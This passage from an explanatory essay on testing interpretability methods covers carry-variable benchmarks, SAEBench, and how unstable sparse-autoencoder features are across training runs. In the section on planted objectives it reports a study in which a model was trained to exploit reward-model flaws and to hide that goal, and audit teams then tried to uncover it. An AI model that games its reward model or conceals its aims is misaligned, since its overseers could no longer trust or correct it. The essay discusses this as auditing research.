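In the second part of the benchmark, the ground truth is a hypothesis about how the model solves a task. For addition, Mueller and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the model uses the procedure taught in schools, in which 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1 because 7 + 5 is more than 9. They copied the supposed carry variable from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, into a run on 17 + 25. If the model carries, and the interpretability method has found where the carry is stored, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

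The best methods gave the predicted answer in at most 65% of cases for Llama-3.1 and did no better than chance for Gemma-2. The researchers accept that these models may have no carry variable or may store it in a nonlinear form. The helix could explain why the variable is missing, because a model that adds angles on a circle with period 100 may not need to carry. Unlike the Doppler law or the liquid-drop formula, the textbook algorithm is in doubt here, so a low score is weak evidence about how well the methods work.

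Scores were much higher for other concepts, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question or the continent a city is in. Distributed alignment search did best overall. It learns directions in the activations such that intervening on them has the effects the hypothesis predicts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw entries of the activation. For the continent, the best scores on Llama-3.1 were 83% for distributed alignment search, 80% for raw entries and 72% for autoencoder features.

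Distributed alignment search needs a hypothesis in advance, so its success is another case of verification being easier than discovery. An autoencoder can be trained without a hypothesis, but Mueller and colleagues still used theirs to select its features. Their result therefore shows only that autoencoders are a poor way to find concepts that researchers can already specify. It doesn't show whether autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody had thought of, which is the main reason to use them.

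SAEBench, a set of tests released by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, covers only sparse autoencoders. Its ground truth is mostly labels for texts and facts. One test checks whether a single feature can identify a labelled concept, and another checks whether changing features alters one attribute of an entity without affecting others. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used these tests to compare two ways of choosing training data. Choosing activations at random generally gave better reconstructions and more precise interventions. Choosing ones that were as different as possible gave features that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons. Which autoencoder is better therefore depends on the test, even for the same language model.

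### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can also train a language model to have a hidden goal and ask others to find it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for instance by adding something to an answer that was said to raise its score even when it made the answer worse. They also trained the model not to reveal this goal.

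Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three that found it had access to the model's weights and training data and could use sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only query the model and failed.

This ground truth is closer than a law of physics to what auditors of real models want to know. But it concerns what the researchers trained the model to do, not how the model does it, so the audit cannot test claims about mechanism. The audit also doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could search the training data too. A goal deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. As with a planted circuit, success shows that a set of tools can work, but estimating how often they do takes many such models.

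### Autoencoders that learn different features

Most of these tests examine one trained autoencoder at a time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

One study compared two autoencoders by pairing their features one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. It did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features for a language model with 160 million parameters, and 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

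Adding more autoencoders increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the most similar feature in another autoencoder responded to scattered characters inside longer words. A feature's clear meaning is therefore not evidence that another run would find it.

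The instability depends on the design and the amount of training. Autoencoders that penalise the total strength of their features, the older design, agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's after 5 million.

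A mathematical result in the same paper helps explain why. With enough data, two autoencoders will agree if training finds the best possible solution and only one set of features achieves it. The second condition is doubtful. Costa and Tolooshams note that classical proofs that an autoencoder can recover the true features typically assume that the features occur independently and that their directions overlap little. Neither the words in a text nor the volume and surface terms of a nucleus occur independently.

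Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others, who found that unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and fall within small groups of directions that do recur. Different runs may therefore represent the same information along different axes. That would be reassuring for prediction but not for interpretation, because a researcher who named the features from two runs would still give two different accounts of the same model.

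The physics networks had the same problem. In the neutrino model, the feature for flagged pulses passed validation in only one of four autoencoders, but known quantities at least helped the researchers decide which features to keep. In a language model, researchers can often check a feature only by repeating the training. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make reproducible, falsifiable claims.

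### What a physics test can rule out

Counterexamples from physics tests carry over to language models better than scores do. A circle in a small network's embeddings is compatible with two algorithms, so researchers can't infer the clock algorithm from a circle alone in a network of any size. Likewise, the radar network and the neutrino model are counterexamples to the inference that a network uses a quantity because a probe can read it. A physics test can therefore be used to reject an unreliable inference or to refute a claim that a method works on every network.

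Testing on physics is less reliable for ruling out a method altogether, as the planted circuit and GPT-2 show. A failure in physics counts against using a method on text only if text would cause the same failure. If an autoencoder finds "features" in a network with random weights, researchers should expect the same problem with text, and Heap and colleagues did find it there. But an autoencoder that can't represent a wave with one feature may have no such problem with words.

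No physics test can certify an interpretation of a language model. It can't establish the method's error rates on text, whether a list of features is complete, or whether the model's concepts match human ones. The claim that language models add numbers using a helix is credible because Kantamneni and Tegmark intervened in the models and compared the result with alternatives and a shuffled control. They knew what to look for from work on small networks and had practiced the test in the study of springs, but they couldn't have learned from either whether Llama or GPT-J adds numbers that way.
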